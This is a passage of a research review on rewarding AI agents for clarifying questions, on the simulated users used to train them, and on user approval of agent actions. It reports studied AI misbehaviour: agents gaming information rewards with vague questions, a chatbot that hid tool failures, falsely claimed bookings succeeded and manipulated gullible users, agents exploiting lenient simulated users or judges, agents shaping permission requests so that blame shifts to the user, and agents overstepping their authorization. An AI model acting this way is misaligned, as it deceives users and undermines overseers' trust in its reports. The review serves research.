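| Qwen2.5 7B, without the bonus | 27 | 30 | 133 |
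| Gemma 2 9B, full reward | 130 | 26 | 30 |
| Zephyr 7B, full reward | 114 | 37 | 46 |

Li, Wu and Meng measure selectivity by subtracting the false-ask rate from recall. Adding the information reward to the bonus raised the Qwen model's score slightly, from 0.596 to 0.613. In the table, the model asked 18 more needed questions and 78 more needless ones. Subtracting one rate from the other treats the two groups of queries as equally large, which hides most of the added burden on users.

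The figures for accuracy after asking are also a weaker measure than they seem of how well the model used the answers it needed. They cover only the queries the model chose to ask about, and with the full reward most of those were clear.

The design of the bonus may contribute to the needless questions. Suppose the model believes a query has probability p of being ambiguous. The average bonus is then 0.3p − 0.3(1 − p) = 0.6p − 0.3 if it asks and −0.3p if it doesn't, so asking scores higher when p is above one-third. If the model also received 0.3 for staying silent on a clear query, the threshold would be one-half. Li, Wu and Meng left out that reward so that positive bonuses would go only to useful clarification, but this also makes the model less cautious about bothering the user. Changing the 0.3 to another positive number wouldn't move the threshold, because it would scale every bonus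 and penalty equally. The threshold is only approximate, since the reward for the right answer and the algorithm's normalization also affect the decision.

The other two models asked far fewer needless questions under the same reward. Apparently, 83% of Gemma's questions were needed. The reward evidently doesn't force a model to ask too many questions, but with one run per model, it is hard to tell whether the difference is due to the models or to chance.

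The Qwen model also rarely asked questions on two general-knowledge datasets that it hadn't seen in training, doing so 5.6% of the time on TriviaQA and 9.4% on NQ Open. Li, Wu and Meng take this as evidence of restraint, but it could also mean that the model missed ambiguities. NQ Open draws its queries from the same source as AmbigNQ, another dataset they use, in which 79% of the queries are ambiguous.

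### InfoPO: rewarding a change in the next action

CIGAsk needs to know the right answer to every training query. *InfoPO* avoids this by measuring how much a reply changes the agent's own next action. Once the agent has received a reply and acted on it, the model calculates how probable that action was with the reply in the conversation, and how probable it would have been if the reply had been "No information found." The reward is

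average over the words of the next action of [log P(word | with the reply) − log P(word | without the reply)].

If an agent asks for an order number and then uses it to look up the order, the question earns a high reward because the number would have been almost impossible to guess. If the agent already had the number, the question earns little because the agent could have made the same look-up without asking. The same calculation applies to results from tools, so the agent also earns rewards for useful searches.

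*InfoPO* sorted the agent's actions on τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench, into categories and compared their average rewards. Good actions earned 0.380, while meaningless ones, including repeated questions, invalid tool calls and empty messages, earned 0.017.

Unlike CIGAsk's reward, this one has the weakness of measuring whether the next action changed, not whether it improved. An agent earns a reward for asking the user to choose between two equally good sorting methods, because the reply determines its next action. It also earns a reward when a mistaken reply sends it in the wrong direction.

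*InfoPO* therefore combines the information reward with the reward for completing the task. A gate reduces the weight of the information reward when the attempts at a task differ in how well they turned out:

gate = 1 / (1 + exp(s/T)),

where s is the standard deviation of the task rewards and T is a setting. If all the attempts fail, s is zero and the gate is 0.5. If half succeed and earn 1, s is 0.5. With the T of 0.5 that *InfoPO* used on two of its three benchmarks, the gate then falls to 0.27. On τ²-Bench, T was 0.05, which brings the gate almost to zero. The information reward mainly guides the model when the task reward can't. At the start of training on τ²-Bench, every attempt had the same outcome in 76% of the groups for the Qwen2.5 model.

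### Whether open questions could exploit the reward

To check whether generic questions could earn the reward, *InfoPO* compared them with targeted questions, which ask for a specific item such as a customer number. The table shows the results with and without the gate.

| Measure | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the 10% of turns with the highest information reward | 58.8% | 32.3% |
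| Generic questions among the same turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average information reward, targeted questions | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Average information reward, generic questions | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Correlation between response length and information reward | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Average number of turns | 10.4 | 13.5 |
| Average response length | 105 | 141 |

Without the gate, generic questions earned more than targeted ones, and conversations became longer. Both versions used the same formula for the information reward, so the formula doesn't prevent empty questions unless the task reward limits it.

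Even with the gate, generic questions earned on average more than half as much as targeted ones. Some generic questions may have been reasonable, since the category includes openings such as "How can I help you today?" The test also misses some bad questions, because a question counts as targeted if it asks for an item on a predefined list, even if the agent already has that item or could look it up.

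The gate also improved the agents' success. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 0.455 over 13 measures with the gate and 0.400 without it. The best of three other reinforcement learning methods scored 0.410, so the ungated information reward brought no clear benefit. Training on the information reward alone gave 0.312, not far above the untrained model's 0.267. For Qwen3 4B, the same training gave 0.319, slightly below the untrained model's 0.326.

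Performance was stable when the information reward had a weight between 0.1 and 0.5 but dropped significantly at 2.0. *InfoPO* attributes the drop to the agent prioritizing feedback over finishing the task.

*InfoPO* also proves that an agent can't reliably succeed without gaining a minimum amount of information. For example, if a user is equally likely to want any of eight things, an agent that gets it right 90% of the time needs an expected total gain of at least 1.56 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). But the proof doesn't show that gaining more than the minimum makes the agent more useful.

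### When information is not worth having

Information gain doesn't measure how much harm the uncertainty would have caused. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) proves that choosing by information gain can capture an arbitrarily small fraction of the available value.

The example in its proof is easy to adapt to an agent. Suppose an agent doesn't know which of two file names the user prefers, and either is equally likely. It also thinks there is a 10% chance that a database is the live one. Choosing the wrong file name does 1 unit of harm, and a mistake about the database does 100. Asking about the file name provides 1 bit of information and prevents 0.5 units of expected harm. Asking about the database provides only 0.47 bits but prevents 10 units. An agent that can ask only one question and maximizes information gain will ask about the file name.

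CIGAsk creates a similar distortion by using logarithms. A reply that raises the chance of a right answer from 1% to 10% has a gain of 2.3, which CIGAsk caps at 2.0. A reply that raises it from 50% to 100% has a gain of 0.69, although it prevents more than five times as many wrong answers. The reward for the final answer partly corrects this.

Deng and colleagues' reward is probably higher for details that are hard to predict. In their example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of shoes. Asking the customer to confirm the exchange earned −0.05, while asking how they wanted to pay earned 0.65, because the reply contained a long gift-card number that was part of the goal text. The payment question was useful, but a yes-or-no question about something more important might earn less because "yes" is easier to guess than a seven-digit number.

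Information rewards can also encourage redundant questions, because they compare having the reply with not having it, even when the agent could have found the same fact itself. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, analysed 19,022 steps from τ-bench and found that 89.1% of the cases of missing information concerned facts about the outside world, such as the state of a booking, and 10.9% concerned the user's wishes. If an agent asks the user for a ticket number that is in the database, the reply may make the right action much more likely, so the agent earns a reward for asking when it should have looked the number up.

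One proposed solution has the system decide where to get information before it chooses a question. The system generates several interpretations of what the user might mean and predicts the next action under each. If the predictions differ, it asks the user. If the user's aim seems clear but the next action doesn't, it uses its tools. Training then rewards questions to the user for clarifying the goal and tool calls for clarifying the next action.

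Another option is to give each missing detail a value. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, did this for requests to generate images. They took detailed descriptions, gave each detail a weight for its importance and hid some of the details from the assistant. The assistant could question a simulated user and then had to write the full description. Its reward was

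total weight of the hidden details in its description / total weight of all the hidden details.

An assistant that asks a good question but ignores the reply gets no credit for it, and one that guesses correctly gets as much credit as one that asks. The weights made little difference here, since scores with and without them correlated at 0.985 or higher. They would probably matter more where one mistake is far worse than another, as with the database.

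Pranav M R and colleagues also tested the trained assistant with 76 people in 456 sessions. It helped them match a reference image better than the untrained assistant did, with fewer questions and in less time. This is the best evidence that rewarding recovered information can help real users, although a wrong detail in a picture does less harm than a wrong change to a database.

### Q&D: learning from what happens after a question

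A question may also be valuable because it makes a later, better question possible. Q&D, the method in *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, accounts for this by stopping a recorded run at some point, sampling eight alternative questions and continuing the run to the end after each one. The model then learns to prefer the question whose continuation found the required evidence sooner, so no judge has to decide whether a question sounds useful.

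Judging questions by their wording seems difficult. When two people compared pairs of candidate questions, they agreed on which was better only 68% of the time, when they would have agreed about half the time by chance.

Q&D trained its model on search queries to a collection of documents, not on questions to people. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several look-ups in sequence, the trained 8-billion-parameter model found 90% of the required evidence, compared with 78% for the untrained model after the same number of queries. The extra evidence did not detectably improve the final answers.

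Teaching the model to stop was harder than teaching it to ask. The table shows how it behaved on MuSiQue development tasks after different kinds of training. The first column of figures gives the percentage of decisions on which the model stopped when it had all the evidence, and the second gives the percentage on which it asked when it didn't.

| Training | Stops when finished | Asks when unfinished | Questions per task |
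|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 96.4 | 6.29 |
| Imitating good decisions | 95.1 | 86.8 | 3.05 |
| Preferring better questions | 98.7 | 86.0 | 2.47 |
| Preferring to ask rather than stop too early | 10.1 | 99.6 | 6.95 |
| Both preferences, final version | 42.7 | 94.2 | 4.23 |

Teaching the model which questions were better made it stop almost every time the evidence was complete, but it also stopped more often when evidence was still missing. Adding comparisons that favored asking over stopping too early fixed most of that problem, but the model then continued more than half the time after the evidence was complete. This isn't surprising, since the final stage seems to have had no comparisons that favored stopping once the evidence was complete. A developer who uses this method would probably need both kinds of comparison.

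The trained model also did well in a customer-service agent without further training. In one example, an untrained agent asks a customer sixteen times for an email address and order number that the customer can't provide. The trained one uses the customer's name and ZIP code to find the account, then the order. With the trained model, the agent completed about a third of 25 retail tasks, up from about an eighth, and asked 1.3 to 1.4 fewer questions per conversation. The sample is small, but the trained model did better on ten tasks and worse on none. Learning to search seems to have reduced redundant questions, which a reward for information from the user might have encouraged.

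### What the trainer has to know in advance

Most of these methods need information found only in a prepared dataset. CIGAsk requires the right answer and a label for ambiguity, Deng and colleagues use the customer's true goal, and Q&D uses a list of the evidence each task requires. *InfoPO* needs none of these for its information reward, but it needs a task reward to limit the effect of that reward, and someone must be able to tell whether the task succeeded. A company that wants to train on its own users' requests will often have no record of what those users wanted.

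The reward also depends on how accurately the simulated user replies. When Li, Wu and Meng replaced GPT-4o with a 7B model as the user, the results barely changed, but with a 3B model, recall fell to 0.462. In a check of eight cases, the 3B model's reply matched what the user was supposed to want in only one, which may explain the drop. In one case, the agent asked which period the user meant and the simulated user named the wrong one, so a good question could earn a penalty. A lenient simulated user can instead reward poor questions. In early experiments, Deng and colleagues found that their model learned to collect the information reward with vague questions.

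None of these experiments trained a model with more than 9 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models that companies now use as agents, which already ask better questions without special training. In CIGAsk, the information reward made much less difference to the 7B model than to the 3B one. If that trend continues, rewarding a large model for informative questions may help little, and the harder problem will be teaching it when to ask.

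## Choosing a simulated user that the agent cannot exploit

Most of the scores and rewards described so far depend on a language model that plays the user. That model determines which questions get answered and how much information the answers contain, and in some designs it also rates the agent. An agent in training can therefore earn reward by learning what this one model responds to, no matter how carefully the developer writes the scoring formula.

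### How a simulated user works, and how it can be lenient

To build a simulated user, a developer gives a language model a private description of the person it should play. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) explains that in the τ-bench family of customer-service tests, this description covers the customer's goal and what the customer does and doesn't know. Standing rules tell the model to wait for a question before revealing a fact. In some tasks, the simulated user also has tools, such as a switch for a phone's airplane mode. At each turn, the model reads the description and the conversation so far and writes the next message, and the agent sees only the messages.

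The model playing the user has every missing fact in front of it, and only an instruction stops it from revealing them all. If it answers a vague question such as "Could you tell me more?" with the missing fact, CIGAsk's information reward is about as high as for a question that asked for that fact specifically. If it gives the facts in its opening message, the agent has no need to ask, and training teaches it to start work immediately.

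A simulated user may also answer any number of questions without giving up. Suppose an agent would succeed 60% of the time, and asking one more weak question would raise this to 62%. With such a simulated user, asking improves the agent's score. But if 5% of real users would give up when they read the question, the success rate with real users would be 0.95 × 62%, or about 59%, and the agent would do better not to ask.

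Generous ratings cause a different problem, because if the simulated user gives nearly every conversation top marks, the ratings contain little information about whether the questions were worth answering. Training then magnifies the small differences that remain, which may come from polite phrasing.

### How simulated users compare with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured these faults by putting people in the simulated user's place. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three conversations per task. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. Both the people and the models talked to the same agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

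The table compares people with GPT-4o, one of the 31 models. It gives the percentage of the customer's messages that had each feature.

| Feature of the message | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| Polite words such as "please" | 15.3 | 49.0 |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| A change of plan or an alternative request | 8.4 | 19.1 |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the person playing the customer typed only a name and a ZIP code, and later couldn't say which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, mentioned that it had forgotten the order number, and then gave the refund method along with its confirmation. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

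A simulated user can also approve an action that a real person would refuse. In one example, a customer wanted to change a trip from New York to Chicago, but the agent found a booking for a different trip. A person playing the customer refused the change and repeated that it was the wrong reservation. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologized and told the agent to add three bags to the wrong reservation. An agent trained with such a user could learn that asking for permission works even when the proposed action is wrong.

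Zhou and colleagues combine six measures into a likeness score from 0 to 100. Four of them compare behaviour: style, the amount and timing of information, clarification, and reactions to errors. If a feature has rate M among simulated users and H among people, its score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

For example, GPT-4o's polite words score 100 × 2 × 15.3 / 64.3 = 48. The other two measures compare the agent's success rates and the users' ratings. DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest to people, with an overall score of 76.0. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably more lifelike. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7.

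For scoring an agent's questions, the separate measures are more useful than the total. About 42% of DeepSeek's shortfall comes from style, which an agent can hardly exploit. Another 23% comes from the ratings, and only 11% from the amount and timing of information.

The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with human users and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. Most of the general-purpose models made the tasks easier than people did. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or characters made them harder, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models understanding the instructions poorly. The people were also playing a part, with an instruction sheet beside the chat window, so customers with a real problem might behave differently.

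### Ratings of the questions

After each conversation, people answered eight survey questions, including whether the agent had asked too few, too many or about the right number of clarifying questions, and whether answering them took low, medium or high effort. GPT-5.1 filled in the same survey. It rated task completion slightly lower than people did, but rated the experience higher. The largest differences were on whether the agent seemed human, where GPT-5.1 scored it 1.11 points higher on a three-point scale, and on willingness to use it again, where the difference was 0.83 points on a five-point scale.

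People rated the amount of questions and the effort of answering them nearly the same whether τ-bench marked a conversation as passed or failed. This may partly reflect flaws in τ-bench's marking, since people judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failed to be successful. Either way, a reward for completing the task can't replace a rating of the questions, and a simulated rating from GPT-5.1 is a doubtful substitute because the model tends to rate generously.

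### Why the agent's success rate doesn't reveal a bad simulated user

None of the likeness measures checks whether the simulated user revealed a fact before the agent asked for it. Jain and Sandhu tested this by having Claude Opus 4.8 turn each task's private description and rules into a few checks on the user's behavior, then grade the conversations. A conversation counted as faithful only if the simulated user passed every check. The agent was always GPT-5.5, working on 375 tasks in telecom support, air travel, retail and banking.

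| Simulated user | Faithful conversations | Agent's success rate | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.864 | 0.796 | $0.056 |
| Gemma 31B | 0.845 | 0.737 | $0.018 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.778 | 0.784 | $0.184 |
| Gemma 26B | 0.759 | 0.720 | $0.015 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.752 | 0.720 | $0.006 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 0.612 | 0.779 | $0.025 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.599 | 0.644 | $0.014 |

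The same agent scored from 0.644 to 0.796 with different simulated users, a range that could easily change which of two agents looks better. The most faithful simulated user produced the highest success rate, so a high rate does not by itself show that the user was lenient. Some unfaithful users made the agent fail by abandoning their goal or stopping too early. This happened in only 134 cases, but it reduced the agent's pass rate by about 52 percentage points.

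Early disclosure was the most common fault, with 480 cases. For example, one simulated user opened a call to telecom support by giving a name and phone number that the agent hadn't asked for. Early disclosure changed the pass rate by only 4 points on average, and not always in the same direction. But in successful conversations, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions when the user revealed too much. In training, the agent would have earned the same reward for these conversations despite finding out less.

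These scores measure how well the simulated user follows its instructions, not how closely it resembles a real person. Some real customers start by giving their name and number, and an agent trained only with users who withhold everything might learn to ask for facts that people would have offered. The checks also miss some faults. Of the 54 telecom conversations in which the simulated user didn't take an action it should have taken, 23 passed every check.

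### Which people the simulated user resembles

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) also found that results depend on the simulated user. A GPT-4o agent completed 67.0% of τ-bench's retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

They then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of these tasks. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in three of five runs with a simulated user, it succeeded with Americans only 39.0% of the time. On tasks where it had failed all five runs, it succeeded with Americans 30.8% of the time. Part of this improvement is probably a selection effect. An agent that can complete a task one time in five will still fail all five runs about a third of the time, so the tasks it always failed with the simulated user included some it could sometimes complete.

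The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated success rates were also less accurate for the second group, missing the real ones by 20.3 points on average, compared with 11.7 for the first.

Conversations with real and simulated users also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with each and blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with real users, compared with 40% with simulated ones. Real users misunderstand, leave things out and follow instructions only in part, which is when a good question would help most. An agent that trains with simulated users gets less practice at handling these problems.

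Simulated users may be no better at deciding when to trust an agent. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) gave language models the start of an AI's answer and asked whether they would rely on it or look it up. In an earlier study, people had relied on confidently worded answers about law 83% of the time and on hesitant ones 7% of the time. Phi 3.5 mini relied on 86% of the confident answers and 69% of the hesitant ones. Qwen2.5 7B relied on 8% of the confident answers and none of the hesitant ones. The best of the larger models, which Wang and Hu tested by a different method, was still wrong by 22.5 points on average. These are fairly small open models, and newer ones may do better. But a developer who wants to score permission requests has little reason to assume that a simulated user will refuse when a person would.

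### When training exploits the simulated user

In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) observed an agent adapting to its simulated user. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to handle customer requests, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer. In one run they set the customer's temperature, which controls how much its wording varies, to 0.1, so that it answered in much the same way each time. In another they set it to 1.0.

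Reward rose faster and higher when the agent trained with the predictable customer. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer in a test on retail tasks, that agent's score peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. Its score stayed high with DeepSeek as the customer, so the training reward did not reveal the drop. The agent trained with the more varied customer earned less reward, but its score with GPT-4.1 held up and eventually passed the other agent's.

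This method bases the reward on the final state of a database, so generous ratings can't explain the result. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek. A milder explanation is that the agent adapted to one way of writing and became worse at understanding others. GPT-4.1 is also a simulated user, so the test doesn't show how the agent would do with people, but an agent that can't handle a second language model is unlikely to do well with them.

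In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) found that needless questions were among the tricks that raised scores from a weak judge. They trained a small model to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation, the skill a simulated user needs. The judge, a model with 3 billion parameters, compared each prediction with the person's actual words and rewarded similar meaning and completeness.

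The reward rose throughout training while the replies became less human. In blind comparisons with the real replies, the model's replies won 36.5% of the time before training and never afterwards. The model had learned to write very long replies, repeat what the other speaker had said, offer several replies at once in parentheses and add unnecessary clarifying questions. The judge may have given these replies high scores because a long reply full of questions is more likely to touch on what the person actually said.

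Filters and a reward based on length stopped some of these tricks but led to new ones. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training. Before training, the small judge's scores had correlated fairly well with Claude's, at above 0.5, but this agreement on ordinary replies didn't show that the small judge would resist being exploited during training.

### Agents that single out the lenient users

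An older experiment shows that an agent can treat lenient users differently from the rest. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small chat model, on approval and disapproval from simulated users. In one setting, the user asked for a booking and the booking tool failed. Users tended to disapprove when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned not to mention it. Sometimes it claimed that the booking had succeeded or cast doubt on the trip. It also hid the failure by asking the user perfunctory questions, as if the booking were still in progress.

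In another setting, where users wanted encouragement for harmful habits, Williams and colleagues made only some users gullible. Even when only 2% were gullible, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else sound advice. Using a language model to filter out problematic conversations helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation. The descriptions made gullible users easy to spot, but a lenient simulated user may be just as easy to spot because its messages are long, polite and complete.

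Later research examines the ordinary flaws of simulated users, as in the experiment with DeepSeek, rather than planted weaknesses. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) treats a simulated user's habit of agreeing with the agent's mistakes as a flaw that training can exploit, and trains the simulated user to behave more like people. Manipulation remains a concern. *MIMESIS* (2026), which uses a learned simulated user to train agents, warns that higher rewards do not guarantee that users benefit, particularly when the agent's task is to persuade them.

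### Remedies and what they cost

The surest way to stop a simulated user from revealing too much is to prevent it from composing its own answers. In HiL-Bench, a judge can only return a prepared answer or reject the question. This approach requires someone to write the answers for every task, and it gives the agent no practice with vague or mistaken replies.

*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) keeps the free conversation but splits the user's goal into separate facts and tracks which ones the user has conveyed. A developer could use this record to check that each fact came out only after the agent asked about it. These simulated users can also lose patience, and each failure or delay by the agent makes an angry reply more likely. To discourage bad questions, a developer would have to count repeated or needless questions as failures too. Choosing how fast patience runs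 out is difficult, because an agent that trains with very impatient users will learn to guess.

A developer can also search for simulated users who make the agent fail. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) does this while holding the user's intent fixed, and exposes weaknesses even in frontier models. If the intent could change, the search could make the agent fail just by changing what the user wants. The method has worked on tasks whose success a program can check. Where a language model has to judge success, the search might exploit the judge.

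Telling a model to act more like a person takes almost no effort, but the results are uneven. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and push back. On 50 tasks, the share of its words that came in the first two messages fell from 43% to 38%, closer to the 32% for people. But the share of its messages that expressed uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and its overall score for likeness to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

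Using several models as users makes it harder for the agent to adapt to any one of them, and Zeng and colleagues' result suggests that even raising the temperature helps. But some of those models may still be lenient. If a chatbot can pick out 2% of its users, a few lenient models may be enough to teach an agent bad habits that it shows only with them. Developers should therefore check rewards and question counts for each simulated user separately. Models from different companies may also share faults, as *MIMESIS* acknowledges about the nine simulated users in its tests.

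A more faithful simulated user does not have to be expensive. For a round of training with 64 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, Jain and Sandhu estimate that simulating the user would cost about $1,100 with Gemma 31B. Gemini 3.5 Flash would cost about $3,600 and be faithful in only 2% more of the conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most expensive model they tested, was less faithful than either.

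### Learning from real conversations

Training the simulated user on human conversations seems to help more than better prompting. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained a small chat assistant several times, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model prompted to play a person, and another was the same model fine-tuned on messages people had written to chatbots. They then compared the resulting assistants in a study with 283 people.

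The assistant trained with the role-playing model won 51% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance, even though its reward had risen during training. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned model won 58%, with a margin of error of about 4 points. On a benchmark of real requests, the assistant trained with the role-playing model won 55%, or 61% when that model was given varied personas, and the assistant trained with the fine-tuned model won 68%. Using a larger fine-tuned model raised that assistant's win rate to 75%, but using a larger role-playing model made little difference.

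Suh and colleagues also found that the assistant trained with the role-playing model did much worse when paired with the fine-tuned one, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned model did well with both. Before paying for a study with people, a developer can therefore test an agent with a simulated user it wasn't trained with and treat a large drop in performance as a warning sign.

This is good evidence that training with simulated users can help real ones, and it agrees with the user studies of PPP and of the assistant for image requests. But it concerns chat, and the fine-tuned model's advantage was largest in creative writing and undetectable in mathematics and coding. People's preference for one assistant over another also doesn't show that the preferred assistant asked better questions.

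Models trained on human messages, however, stray from the task. UserLM-8B, one of the specialized models in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) tries to correct this with further training that rewards both qualities, which again raises the problem of choosing a reward. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) finds that rewarding a model for being hard to tell from the real user works better than rewarding it for producing similar content, but warns that such a model could also impersonate people.

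Gandhi and colleagues got their best results by training the model, without a judge, to assign a high probability to what the person had really said. Its replies then did about as well as the real ones in blind comparisons. Some newer models are already close to people in particular respects. An 8-billion-parameter model from *OdysSim* (2026) scored 93.2 for reactions to errors on Zhou and colleagues' scale, nearly the same as real users, although this is only one of the six measures.

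Any claim about real users still needs a check with people, but the check can be small. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard cases. The developer can then report whether the agents rank in the same order with people as in simulation. If the score covers asking questions, the developer should also survey people about the number of questions and the effort of answering them. With 150 independent conversations per agent, if 20% of users say there were too many questions, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect an agent that has learned to ask too many questions because its simulated user tolerates them.

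## Keeping the agent from shifting responsibility or steering the user's answer

If a score treats every approval as proof of good conduct, an agent can game it even when the simulated user behaves exactly like a person, because people also approve things they don't understand. The agent can get full marks for an approval from a user who had no real chance to refuse. If the action goes wrong, it will look from the record as though the user made the decision.

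### How a yes can move the blame

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent plans to delete a folder that holds the only copy of last year's invoices. It could ask vaguely whether it may clean up some old files. It could bundle the deletion with emptying the recycle bin and clearing the browser cache, so that the user has to accept or refuse all three. Or it could show an accurate command that the user can't judge because they don't recognize the folder name.

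A score that counts approvals would give all these requests at least as much credit as a clear question about the invoices. They would get more credit than the clear question if approved actions earn more than refused ones, because a user who knew about the invoices would probably refuse. Training can therefore push an agent towards such requests even if the agent has nothing like a wish to avoid blame.

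In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) analysed high-profile accidents involving automated systems and gave that name to the pattern of blaming a human who had little control over what the system did. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

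Taking choices away from people doesn't necessarily lead them to blame the system more. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had an AI system limit people overseeing a task to six, four, two or one options. The number of options made no difference to how responsible participants considered the AI or its developer.

Prompts that users can't judge have contributed to real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

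A clearer description of the command may not be enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. Sending a spreadsheet to a colleague looks harmless unless the user remembers that the agent added salary data to it ten steps earlier. Mixing different requests in one question also makes the answer harder to use. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a plain "yes" settled simple permission questions 97.5% of the time but was far less reliable for mixed ones.

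### What an approval rate can show

People approve nearly everything that coding agents ask for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

This rate is a poor measure of how carefully people review the prompts. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refuses only that one approves 99.9% of requests, and someone who approves everything without reading approves 100%. Users who approve 97% refuse more often than the perfect reviewer would, but they may be refusing the wrong requests. The rate can show that most interruptions changed nothing, which helps in deciding how many prompts to send. To find out whether approval protects anyone, a tester needs to include requests that people ought to refuse.

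Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers working on a coding task. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But low stakes alone can't easily explain the decline during a session, since the stakes were equally low at the start. The testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic published the result in support of replacing manual approval with an automated check, and it chose the commands, the interface and the comparison, so the result deserves some caution.

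The decline fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention after approving many similar prompts. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. Repeated approval may reflect habit or pressure instead of trust. The problem is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* recounts earlier findings that few people read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app, and that people accepted familiar-looking consent dialogs out of habit.

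People push back more when they are asked to approve a plan. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Users may reject a plan just because they want a different one, but the rate suggests that they read plans before answering.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) also found that approvals can carry information. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on each action approved 94.1% of the required actions and 40.3% of the unrequested ones. Some approvals of unrequested actions were probably sensible. 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling.

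Another group in Yan's study wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they left most decisions until the agent was working. They approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a participant's explicit approval. Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group, so assignment to the groups was not fully random. Participants in all the groups reported feeling highly in control, including those who had blocked the fewest unrequested actions. A survey question about feeling in control would therefore be a poor substitute for the approval rate.

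### Whether agents that ask overstep less

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence in favour of asking. It introduces AuthorizationBench, a benchmark of 286 tasks expanded from 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. Each task specifies what counts as finishing and which actions lie outside the user's request. In one, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent oversteps if it posts a reply from the user's account. The software doesn't block such actions, and the agent can contact the user at any time.

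Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs across four models. The rate was about the same, 19.1%, in runs where the agent completed the task. More reasoning made almost no difference, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

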